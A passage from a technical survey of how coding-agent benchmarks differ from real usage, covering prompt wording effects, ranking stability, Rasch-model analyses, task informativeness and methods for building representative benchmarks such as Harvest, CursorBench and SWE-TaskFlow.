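The work in usage logs differs from that in most benchmarks, but this affects results only if agents do better at some kinds of work than at others. The available studies suggest that changing the tasks, or only their wording, often moves scores by several points and sometimes by much more. Rankings change less often, and many of the reported changes involve agents that were already nearly tied.

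### The same tasks in users' words

*RealSWE*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Sungkyunkwan University, keeps the tasks the same and changes only the request. The researchers first compared 718 opening requests from SWE-chat with 1,229 problem descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, developers gave only a problem statement, sometimes with extra information such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions contained so little information.

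| What the request contains | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| A problem statement and nothing else | 64.2% | 2.5% |
| Desired behaviour (bug fixes only) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce the fault (bug fixes only) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Details of the environment (bug fixes only) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (feature requests only) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The real requests look sparse partly because the researchers dropped 871 of the 1,589 opening requests they started with, mostly ones written by an agent or another tool. A third of the original set were plans drafted by Claude Code, which probably contain much more detail than a typed request. The 88% therefore describes what people type, and it may understate how often agents receive fuller instructions.

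The researchers then built 381 "task families". Every request in a family has the same code, tests and gold patch, but the requests differ in what information they include and how formally they are written. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each original description by the information they contained, and rewrote them in the casual style of SWE-chat. For the main test, about three quarters of the requests contained only the problem statement, and the rest added some extra information. Seven models attempted every task three times with the same simple scaffold:

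| Model | Original requests | Realistic requests | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% ± 0.6 | 45.9% ± 2.0 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% ± 0.5 | 43.5% ± 0.8 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% ± 1.7 | 41.6% ± 0.9 | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% ± 1.2 | 44.0% ± 1.0 | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% ± 1.4 | 40.7% ± 1.5 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% ± 1.1 | 36.7% ± 2.9 | −5.4 |
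| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% ± 0.5 | 30.1% ± 1.7 | −4.0 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs. All seven models did worse, by 6.4 points on average. The loss was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests.

The researchers tested which information mattered by giving four of the models requests with different parts left out. Adding the desired behaviour to a bare bug report raised the resolve rate by 8.0 points on average, with a clear gain for every model. Removing the extra information, the environment details and the steps to reproduce lowered the resolve rate by only 1.8 points in total. Adding the motivation to a feature request raised it by 3.4 points on average, but the gain was clear for only one model. The casual style alone had no effect distinguishable from chance.

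The large effect of desired behaviour may come partly from the tests. The researchers treated SWE-Bench Pro's added requirements, which describe what the hidden tests check, as part of the request. When they removed the desired behaviour, an agent could fail a test for something nobody had asked it to do. A real developer could add the missing detail in a second message, but the study allowed only one. (The next section covers a JetBrains pilot on splitting prompts.)

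The seven models also don't include the strongest ones available at the time, which may be better at inferring what a user wants. The 6.4-point difference therefore shows that wording matters, but readers can't subtract it from other scores to correct them.

An earlier study, *Saving SWE-Bench* by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble real developers' requests. According to *RealSWE*, the earlier study changed several properties of a request at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them affected the results.

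### Different code and different work

The results in *RealSWE* give a rough estimate of how much the balance between bug fixes and feature requests affects scores. With the original wording, DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved 59.4% of the bug fixes and 48.3% of the feature requests. By the study's labels, bug fixes make up 86.4% of SWE-bench Verified and 56.5% of SWE-Bench Pro. Weighting the model's two rates by each benchmark's mix gives a score of 57.9% for the Verified mix and 54.6% for the Pro mix.

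A selection rule unrelated to the kind of work can have a larger effect. The researchers needed descriptions that contained every type of information, so they could use only 381 of the 1,229 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved 53.9% of those tasks and 63.0% of the rest.

Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev varied the repositories. They ran the agent AutoCodeRover with three models from 2024 on 535 tasks each from SWE-bench and their two new benchmarks:

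| Model | SWE-bench | SWEE-Bench (mostly less popular repositories) | SWA-Bench (applications) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 12.9% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Vergopoulos and colleagues report success rates "up to 40% lower" on the new benchmarks. That figure is the relative size of the largest drop, in which GPT-4o scored 6.4 points lower on SWA-Bench than on SWE-bench. The drop is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku's drop of 2.8 points could be due to chance, and GPT-4o mini did about equally well on all the benchmarks.

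Contamination may account for part of GPT-4o's drop. On SWA-Bench, it resolved 12.2% of the tasks created before its training data ended and 7.2% of the later ones. But it showed almost no such difference on SWEE-Bench, and harder later tasks could also explain the difference on SWA-Bench.

Scores differ most when both the work and the grading change. *AgentRadio* reports that leading models with scores above 80% on SWE-bench resolve only about 35% of the codebase questions in SWE Atlas. To pass, an answer must satisfy every item on a list, which averages 10.5 items according to Raghavendra and colleagues. If the items were independent, an agent that got 90% of them right would pass about a third of the questions. An agent with a low pass rate can therefore still give mostly correct answers.

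Raghavendra and colleagues ran eight models on refactoring tasks with the same simple scaffold. Each model would have passed 60–80% of the tasks if only tests had counted, but the models scored between 10% and 39% because a language model also checked whether the agent had improved the structure and removed the old code. These scores don't show that agents are worse at refactoring than at fixing bugs, since most bug-fixing benchmarks have no such check.

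Shayanfar and colleagues' results suggest that scores could differ even between tasks with the same label and similar grading. As described earlier, successful runs tended to involve changes that were less spread out and less central, and this held for all six of their agents. Failed runs more often involved changes that mix additions with deletions, while successful runs more often involved changes that mostly add or mostly remove code. A benchmark with more of the difficult kinds of change would therefore probably lower all six scores. The study doesn't show by how many points, because it describes successful and failed runs but doesn't report a success rate for each kind of change.

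### Do the agents change places?

A change that lowers every agent's score by about the same amount does not change the ranking. *RealSWE* reports that realistic requests change the ranking, with MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth place to second.

MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place on the original requests to second on the realistic ones, but most of the margins involved are within the variation between runs. On the original requests, it was 1.0 point behind Qwen3.7 Plus and 0.6 behind DeepSeek V4 Flash. On the realistic requests, it was 0.5 points ahead of Qwen and 2.4 ahead of Flash. Only the lead over Flash is clearly larger than the variation between runs, and a different choice of tasks might still change it. The models in first, fifth, sixth and seventh place stayed the same.

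The evidence that realistic requests reorder the models is weak. The researchers report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus (p = 0.040), counting a task as resolved if at least two of its three runs succeeded. The average scores in the table above show a shift of only 1.5 points. Seven models form 21 pairs, so we would expect about one pair to pass this significance test even if wording never affected the ranking.

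The new benchmarks that Vergopoulos and colleagues built also don't clearly change the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4o was 3.0 points ahead on SWE-bench and 0.6 points, or about three tasks, behind on applications. Neither margin is large enough to establish which model was better.

SWE Atlas gives stronger evidence that an agent's position can depend on the kind of work:

| Model | Scaffold | Questions | Test writing | Refactoring |
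|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 40.8% | 44.4% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 40.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 31.2% | 31.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 16.0% | 31.2% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | mini-SWE-agent | 36.3% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | mini-SWE-agent | 36.0% | 43.3% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | mini-SWE-agent | 30.0% | 36.1% | 29.6% |
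| Gemini 3.1 Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 13.5% | 29.8% | 34.0% |

When each model runs in its own company's scaffold, GPT-5.4 leads in test writing and Claude Opus 4.7 leads in refactoring. When both run in mini-SWE-agent, Opus leads in test writing and the two tie in refactoring. These changes could be due to the choice of scaffold or to chance, since there are only 90 test-writing and 70 refactoring tasks.

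Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakness on questions is harder to dismiss because it appears with both the companies' scaffolds and the shared one. With the companies' scaffolds, Gemini is 15 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions but about level with it on the other two kinds of work. With the shared scaffold, it is 16.5 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on questions but 4.4 points ahead on refactoring. Gemini would therefore look much closer to its rivals on a benchmark without questions than on one with many.

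Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, two weaker models, resemble the invented agents A and B from the section on representativeness. With the shared scaffold, their overall scores are nearly the same, at 15.7% and 15.2%. Flash leads by 11.7 points in test writing and trails by 9.5 in refactoring, so their ranking would depend on the task mix. But the 14 combinations of model and scaffold in the full table form 91 pairs, and a contrast this large could appear in one or two of them by chance.

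Rankings also differ between whole benchmarks. In a comparison of ten models, *Before They Can Solve* (2026) found that Kimi K2 ranked fourth on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Gemma 4 26B rose from ninth to sixth. These two models accounted for most of the disagreement between the benchmarks, so the other eight must have ranked in roughly the same order on both.

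Two benchmarks can rank systems differently because of their scoring rules, even when they test the same kind of work. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares eight systems on GSO and SWE-fficiency, which both ask agents to make code run faster. The benchmarks ranked nine of the 28 pairs of systems in opposite orders, and their rank correlation was only 0.45. When the researchers rescored the SWE-fficiency results with a rule like GSO's, the correlation rose to 0.76 and the number of reversed pairs fell to six. Rescoring GSO's results with SWE-fficiency's rule instead made the agreement worse. Eight systems are too few for a precise correlation.

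Agents near the top of a leaderboard can also change places even if the task mix stays the same. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard on which the two leading entries each resolved 396 tasks and six more were within 14 tasks of them. It tested 29 pairs of top entries and found no statistically significant difference within any pair. Dong (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the top ten agents on each of three leaderboards formed at most two distinct tiers. If a new benchmark ranks such agents in a different order, its task mix may not be the reason.

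### Could one ability explain every score?

If coding agents differed only in a single general ability, the best agent would be the best at every kind of work, and the task mix could not change the ranking. Psychologists have a simple model of this kind for exams, called the Rasch model. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply it to coding agents. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and calculates the chance of success from the difference between them:

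P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Suppose agent A has an ability of 1 and agent B an ability of 0:

| | Easier task (β = 0) | Harder task (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 73% | 27% |
| Agent B | 50% | 12% |

Both agents do worse on the harder task, but A is ahead on both. Under this model, the more able agent is more likely to succeed on each task, so changing the task weights cannot change the expected ranking. The mix still strongly affects the agents' scores and the gap between them.

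AIMS, the Stanford lab, fitted the model to the results of 134 systems on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It estimated the systems' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from 80% of the 67,000 results, then predicted the rest. The predictions had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means the model gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time.

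Much of that good fit probably comes from knowing which tasks are easy. Ge and colleagues tested a baseline that ignores the agent and predicts that it will succeed on each task as often as other agents did. On SWE-bench Verified, this baseline reached an AUC of 0.85 for agents it had not seen, compared with 0.93 for a model that also estimated each agent's ability. Many of the 134 systems must also differ widely in strength, which makes a single ability easier to detect.

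A separate skill that few tasks require barely affects AUC. Refactoring makes up about 4% of SWE-bench Verified by Amazon's count. If the Rasch model had an AUC of 0.95 on all the other tasks but predicted refactoring results no better than chance, the overall AUC would still be about 0.91. A skill that no task requires, such as code review, cannot affect the fit at all. The AIMS result is therefore good evidence that one ability explains most of the differences on small Python fixes, but almost no evidence about work that the benchmark leaves out.

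Ge and colleagues provide a better test by fitting a single model to results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, giving each language model and each scaffold one ability score. It reached an AUC of 0.913 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.912 on GSO. Models fitted to those two benchmarks separately reached 0.918 and 0.916, so sharing ability scores across the four benchmarks lowered AUC only slightly. This supports the single-ability view for resolving issues, command-line work and performance optimisation, but none of the four benchmarks focuses on answering questions about code, where Gemini 3.1 Pro fell behind.

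When the researchers left out a whole benchmark and tried to predict its results, the AUC fell to at most 0.70 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.74 for GSO. This shows that a good fit on old tasks isn't enough to forecast scores on new ones. It doesn't refute the single-ability view, because the researchers also had to estimate the difficulty of every new task from its text, code and tests.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) extended the idea beyond coding in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using a similar formula that adds a number for how sharply each benchmark's scores rise with ability. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the scale explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores.

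Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model, and they give coding as one example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall score predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers see this as weak evidence that companies optimise their models for different work.

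Their scale also covers models of very different strength. Claude 2 has an estimated ability of 1.40 and GPT-5 has 2.65, while the ten best models were within about 0.2 of each other. Almost any sensible benchmark would put GPT-5 ahead of Claude 2. But a buyer usually chooses between recent models with similar general ability, so a modest specialisation can matter more than the difference in general ability.

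### How far does a result carry over?

**Absolute scores** carry over poorly from one task mix to another. In *RealSWE*, changing the wording lowered the models' scores by 4 to 8 points, and the study's selection rule changed one model's score by 9 points. Stricter grading can have a much larger effect. Even if a single ability underlies performance on all the tasks, the Rasch model predicts that scores will change whenever task difficulty does.

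Rankings carry over better than scores, at least to similar work. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight benchmarks with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. When the scaffold changed, predictions of scores became less accurate but predictions of rank stayed stable. Using only tasks that 30–70% of earlier attempts had passed cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and largely preserved the ranking. But these smaller sets came from the same benchmarks, so the result is stronger evidence about changes in difficulty than about new kinds of work.

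Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well rankings hold up across different kinds of tasks. They define reliability as the share of the variation in results that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked, so 1 is perfect. Within a single benchmark, rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. For a ranking of models meant to hold across many kinds of agent tasks, the projected reliability was only about 0.44 with one benchmark, but rose to 0.75 when the same number of tasks was spread over nine benchmarks.

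The nine benchmarks include web browsing, customer service and scientific work, so rankings may hold up better between two kinds of coding than across all nine. Changing the scaffold also causes some of the unreliability. Adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10.

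An agent with a large lead on one benchmark will probably lead on similar work, but its score is weak evidence about work the benchmark leaves out. Separate scores for each kind of work are more useful, because a team can use them to check whether its own task mix could change which agent it chooses.

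## Can a benchmark stay hard and still match a stated use?

A team can weight a benchmark's separate scores to match its own mix of work only if the benchmark includes that work. Benchmark builders who want to tell the best agents apart have a reason to leave out routine tasks, because a task that every agent completes doesn't show which is better.

### How much information a task carries

The Rasch model, which predicts success from an agent's ability and a task's difficulty, shows how strong this reason is. A task is useful for measuring ability if a slightly better agent has a noticeably higher chance p of completing it. Under the model, p rises at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of ability. The result of a single attempt also varies by luck, with a variance of p(1 − p). Statisticians define a task's *information* as the square of the rate divided by the variance:

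information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

| Chance of success | Information per task | Tasks needed to equal 100 tasks at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 40% | 0.240 | 104 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 156 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

A task that agents complete 40% of the time provides about five times as much information as one they complete 95% of the time. A benchmark builder who is limited to 500 tasks and wants to rank the leading agents will therefore look for tasks those agents often fail.

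The formula leaves out the cost of running a task. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks, and an average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Leading agents solve fewer than 30% of the tasks. At a 30% success rate, the 20 tasks provide as much information as 88 routine tasks with a 95% success rate, and the *SWE-Marathon* score has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If one marathon attempt costs more than four or five routine ones, the routine tasks would measure general ability more cheaply. But they might not test skills that matter only over many hours, such as keeping track of a long plan.

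### How builders make benchmarks harder

Deng and colleagues designed SWE-Bench Pro to keep measuring progress once SWE-bench Verified was saturated. They selected for difficulty mainly by size, keeping only substantial changes that involve several files. Their ten-line minimum alone would remove at least 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, nearly a third. The best model in their first tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, resolved 43.6% of the public tasks, close to the most informative rate. But the best score had reached 80.3% by July 2026, so the extra difficulty lasted less than a year.

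The size filter also removed work that developers commonly do. Jha and colleagues report that the median change in Harvest, Meta's benchmark of real requests, is 39 lines in two files. The average is 698 lines because a few changes are very large.

METR has had to make its tasks harder for a different kind of score. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds where it crosses 50%. An accurate estimate requires tasks near that length, and the old set had too few for the newest models. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried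 a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to assess abilities that could speed up AI research, so they had good reason to prefer such tasks to a sample of everyday requests.

Long tasks can still differ from real work of the same length. METR describes the tasks in its earlier set as "cleaner" than most paid work because they come with full instructions and a clear test of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general index, and the companies may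 define a task differently, so the true gap could be much smaller. Still, a 33-fold gap suggests that clean tasks overstate the length of tasks agents can handle at work.

The time a task takes a person is also an uneven predictor of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human time with difficulty for 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with human time outside that range. If the same is true of issue-derived tasks, a builder who replaces five-minute fixes with half-hour ones removes common work from the benchmark and makes it hardly any harder.

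The hardest tasks may not have a reliable human completion time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR used rules of thumb to estimate times for tasks that no person completed. Accounting for failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%, though the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%. This uncertainty matters to a team weighting tasks by hours, because the longest tasks would get the most weight.

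### Keeping the routine work

A builder can include extra hard tasks without dropping the routine ones, then use reweighting to restore the target population's shares. Jerzy Neyman's work on random sampling also shows how many items to take from each group. For a benchmark of n tasks, the most precise weighted score comes from giving category c

n_c = n × w_c σ_c / Σ w_j σ_j, where σ_c = √( p_c(1 − p_c) )

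Here w_c is category c's share of the target population, and p_c is the agent's success rate in that category. A category gets more tasks if it makes up more of the work or if its results are harder to predict.

Suppose routine work makes up 70% of a team's requests and an agent completes 95% of it. Hard work makes up the other 30%, and the agent completes 40% of that. Then

routine: 0.7 × √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.153

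hard: 0.3 × √(0.40 × 0.60) = 0.147

The two numbers are almost equal, so the best split is 51% routine and 49% hard. On 500 tasks split this way, the agent's unweighted average would be about 68%. Weighting the routine and hard success rates by 70% and 30% gives 78.5%, which is the score for the team's work.

| Routine tasks | Hard tasks | Standard error of the weighted score | Standard error of the hard-work score |
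|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 150 | 1.45 points | 4.0 points |
| 255 | 245 | 1.34 points | 3.1 points |
| 150 | 350 | 1.47 points | 2.6 points |
| 50 | 450 | 2.27 points | 2.3 points |
| 0 | 500 | no estimate possible | 2.2 points |

Neyman's split improves the weighted score only slightly over the natural 350 and 150, so the builder has a lot of freedom in choosing the mix. A benchmark with 70% hard tasks measures performance on the team's work almost as precisely as one with 30%, and it measures performance on hard tasks much better. It stops matching the team's work only when routine tasks are very scarce or missing, as small changes are from SWE-Bench Pro.

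Costs can change the best split. If a hard task costs four times as much to run as a routine one, a fixed budget gives the most precise score when 67% of the tasks are routine and 33% are hard, which is close to the natural mix. The calculation also requires success rates, which the builder has to estimate from a trial or an earlier model because the benchmark doesn't exist yet.

Rare kinds of work benefit most from oversampling. In Jarmak's example of testing an automatic grader, 950 of every 1,000 items are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A sample of 100 items in those proportions contains two defective ones, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 items of each kind, one miss changes it by only 2.5 points, but the overall figure then needs reweighting to match the original mix.

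### When the aim is to separate the best models

Neyman's method gives a precise score for a stated use, but it doesn't make the best models easy to tell apart. Suppose models C and D both complete 95% of routine work, while C completes 40% of hard work and D completes 46%. If hard work makes up 30% of the stated use, D leads by only 1.8 points. On 500 tasks in Neyman's split, the standard error of that lead is about 1.9 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. On 500 hard tasks, D leads by 6 points with a standard error of 3.1. The mixed benchmark would need about 2,000 tasks to separate the models as clearly.

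No choice of tasks can remove this difference, because C and D are almost equally useful to this team. An AI company may care about D's advantage as a sign of progress, but the team could reasonably choose the cheaper model.

A ranking on hard tasks can also be wrong for the team. If C completes 97% of routine tasks and D 93%, C's weighted score is 79.9% and D's is 78.9%, although D is still 6 points ahead on hard tasks. The Rasch model rules out this kind of reversal, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakness on codebase questions is a reason not to rely on that. To serve both readers, a builder can publish the weighted score and a separate score for hard tasks from the same task set.

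Stricter grading is another way to make routine work informative. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition, which makes coding agents, made its benchmark harder through rules about code quality instead of relying on bigger changes. The benchmark's task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. If an agent passes the tests on 95% of small fixes but a maintainer would merge only half of the passing patches, the success rate falls to about 48% and each task provides five times as much information. The builder doesn't have to drop any common work to get this result. But the stricter score matches a team's use only if the team cares about the same rules, and someone has to judge whether each patch follows them.

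### Turning developers' sessions into tasks

A builder can also start from the stated use and see how hard the resulting tasks are. Jha and colleagues did this at Meta with REAP, an automated system that turns developers' conversations with a coding assistant into tested tasks.

Meta's codebase made this difficult. SWE-bench restores a project to its state before a fix, but Meta keeps its code in one huge shared repository whose search indexes follow the latest version and whose old compilers expire. An old state would soon stop working. REAP therefore leaves the current code in place and undoes only the change that the agent has to make:

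1. It uses logs of accepted AI-written code to match each merged change to the conversation it came from, and drops changes that came from several conversations.
2. It discards requests that tests can't check, automatic messages, and any request that names the finished change. A developer who mentions a change's number could lead the agent straight to the solution.
3. It removes the developer's change from the current code. If later work conflicts with this, the task drops out.
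4. It asks the build system which tests the changed files are likely to affect. An AI agent then reads those tests and keeps the ones that depend on the changed code.
5. It runs each remaining test three times without the change. The first two runs absorb start-up failures, and the test counts only if the third one fails.

The fourth step involves judgement. REAP's agent agreed with the researchers' final verdict on 43 of 50 tests, but the two researchers had agreed on only 70% of them before discussion. Some tasks may therefore use tests that have little to do with the request.

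Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of Harvest's 132 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a percentage point of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind.

These results show that real requests can be hard enough without a filter for difficulty. Jha and colleagues worry that a 58.2% solve rate limits how well the benchmark can separate the best models. But 58% is close to the most informative rate. The small number of tasks seems a bigger problem, since the top score has a standard error of about 4.3 points. The average also includes many tasks that models always solved or always failed, which do little to separate similar models.

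A company can also use a private benchmark to test parts of its own setup that a public benchmark can't cover. Meta tested whether agents did better with files in which its developers explain the local conventions of its code. The files raised the solve rate by 6.4 points for an agent with basic tools but did not help one with about three times as many tools.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also builds its benchmark, CursorBench, from real sessions. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that a tool called Cursor Blame traces saved code back to the request that produced it. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor's evaluation engineer says the team built the benchmark because public scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models. One CursorBench task consists of an error trace and the word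 "fix".

On CursorBench 3.1, Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% at its highest setting, at an average cost of $18.02 per task. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, scored 63.2% at $0.55 per task. A team could use these results to decide whether 9.7 more points are worth about 33 times the price.

CursorBench has also faced pressure to become harder. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* describes CursorBench-3's tasks as notably larger than those in earlier versions and in public benchmarks. Developers seem to give agents larger jobs as the agents improve, so the larger tasks may reflect real use. They may also come from choosing harder sessions, and the leaderboard doesn't give the share of each kind of work.

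### Reshaping tasks that already exist

A benchmark builder without access to a company's code can change how an existing benchmark presents its tasks. SWE-TaskFlow, by Slinko and colleagues, rewrites SWE-Bench Pro's requests to resemble the JetBrains sessions but keeps the original code and tests.

First, a language model splits each issue into three messages. The messages must keep every requirement and add none, and the agent must be able to act on each one when it arrives. This worked for 700 of the 731 public tasks. A model then uses an agent's successful attempt at a task to write questions about how the code behaves. Each question needs a hidden answer that is true both before and after the fix, and a script that runs the code to demonstrate that answer. The final version has 454 questions across 255 tasks.

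To measure how closely the result resembles the sessions, Slinko and colleagues compare three distributions: the number of messages (L), the types of request (T), and which type follows which (R). For a target distribution P and a benchmark distribution Q, with M as their average,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Each similarity S is 1 − JSD, and the overall score is

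TaskFlow Alignment Score = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3)

| Version of the tasks | Number of messages | Request types | Order of requests | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three messages per issue | 49.1 | 74.0 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| With questions at random positions | 83.9 | 81.5 | 67.0 | 77.1 |
| With questions at optimised positions | 84.0 | 81.5 | 68.8 | 77.8 |

Almost all of the rise from 59.6 to 77.8 comes from adding questions, since placing them at random positions gives 77.1. The original one-message tasks score zero because the target includes only sessions with at least three messages. About half of all JetBrains sessions have just one message, so the original format is realistic for many requests that this target leaves out.

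The score can also stay high when a benchmark lacks a large share of the target work. A benchmark would score 81.5 for request types if it lacked types that make up about a third of the target and matched everything else perfectly. SWE-TaskFlow still lacks planning, code review and several other types, so readers need the list of gaps as well as the score.

In a pilot, four models attempted all 700 tasks three times in each format, with the same scaffold. Splitting the issue into three messages roughly doubled the cost but had no consistent effect on the resolve rate, which rose for some models and fell for others by about as much as it varied between runs. The questions added a moderate further cost. The models answered 69.8% to 83.0% of them correctly, so the questions still leave room to distinguish models.

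The pilot suggests that spreading information over several messages matters less than leaving it out. All seven models in *RealSWE* did worse when requests omitted details, while SWE-TaskFlow eventually gives the agent every requirement. The comparison is tentative because the studies used different models and the pilot has no significance tests. But a team choosing an agent for long conversations should probably consider cost as well as the resolve rate.

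Slinko and colleagues describe how another builder could repeat the process for a different use:

1. Name the users, the product, the type of session and the dates.
2. Collect the users' messages. The agent's replies and the code aren't necessary.
3. Label every message with a fixed list of request types, and check that different models assign similar labels.
4. Measure the number of messages, the types and their order.
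5. Label the existing benchmark in the same way and list what it lacks.
6. Generate several versions of each task and select those that bring the whole set closest to the target.
7. Test rare but serious requests separately.

The fit applies only to the chosen target. In a smaller test on 64 tasks, the version with questions at random positions scored only 45.6 against the SWE-chat sessions. SWE-TaskFlow also keeps the tests from SWE-Bench Pro, so it inherits that benchmark's faults. It can't make tasks informative again once agents solve nearly all of them.

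### Replacing old tasks with new ones

Regularly replacing tasks makes it harder for models to memorize the answers. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the collection of issue-derived tasks to keep adding new ones. The process started with about 450,000 Python pull requests and filtered them much as SWE-bench did. A language model then read each project's installation files, wrote set-up instructions and corrected them after errors. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories, and the process produced 21,336 tasks. The first benchmark used 294 of them, from 169 repositories.

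SWE-rebench includes single-file changes, so it drops less routine work than SWE-Bench Pro. But because it still requires an issue, tests and a merged change, new tasks have much the same skew as old ones. Replacing tasks also protects only against memorization. If agents become able to fix almost any ordinary Python bug, they will do well on new ones too.

Collecting tasks automatically makes their quality harder to control. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the human ratings of tasks collected for SWE-bench Verified. The model was 79% accurate at judging whether an issue was clear, but always choosing the more common rating would have been 80% accurate. It was 67% accurate at judging whether the tests were fair, compared with 56% for the same baseline. Labels from such a model can help a builder decide which tasks to inspect, but they are a poor replacement for inspection.

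### Privacy and outside checking

The benchmarks closest to a company's work are usually the hardest for outsiders to examine. Meta can't release Harvest because it contains private code, although Meta does share the instructions for its automatic filters. Another company could use those instructions to build its own benchmark, but nobody outside Meta can check the 58.2% figure.

CursorBench has the added problem that its maker also sells a competing model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent benchmarks but beat both on CursorBench at default settings. Cursor may have trained Composer well for the work its users do, which a benchmark of that work should reward, or Composer may have had practice on tasks unusually like the test. Outsiders can't tell which. Epoch AI also lists CursorBench scores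 but takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so its listing doesn't confirm them.

Public tasks make independent checks possible. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro with OpenAI's own agent software, it got 54.7%, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 50.7% and 54.4%. CAIS blocked ways of looking up the real fix, which may explain part of the difference. Published tasks can also end up in future training data, so SWE-rebench keeps adding new ones. Its team runs every model itself with the same simple scaffold, which makes the results easier to compare but may understate the performance of models that do better with other software.

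As a compromise, Slinko and colleagues published SWE-TaskFlow's tasks, the code that generates them and the agents' attempts, but no users' messages. Outsiders can repeat the pilot, though they can't check how JetBrains measured the target.

### Comparing scores from different dates

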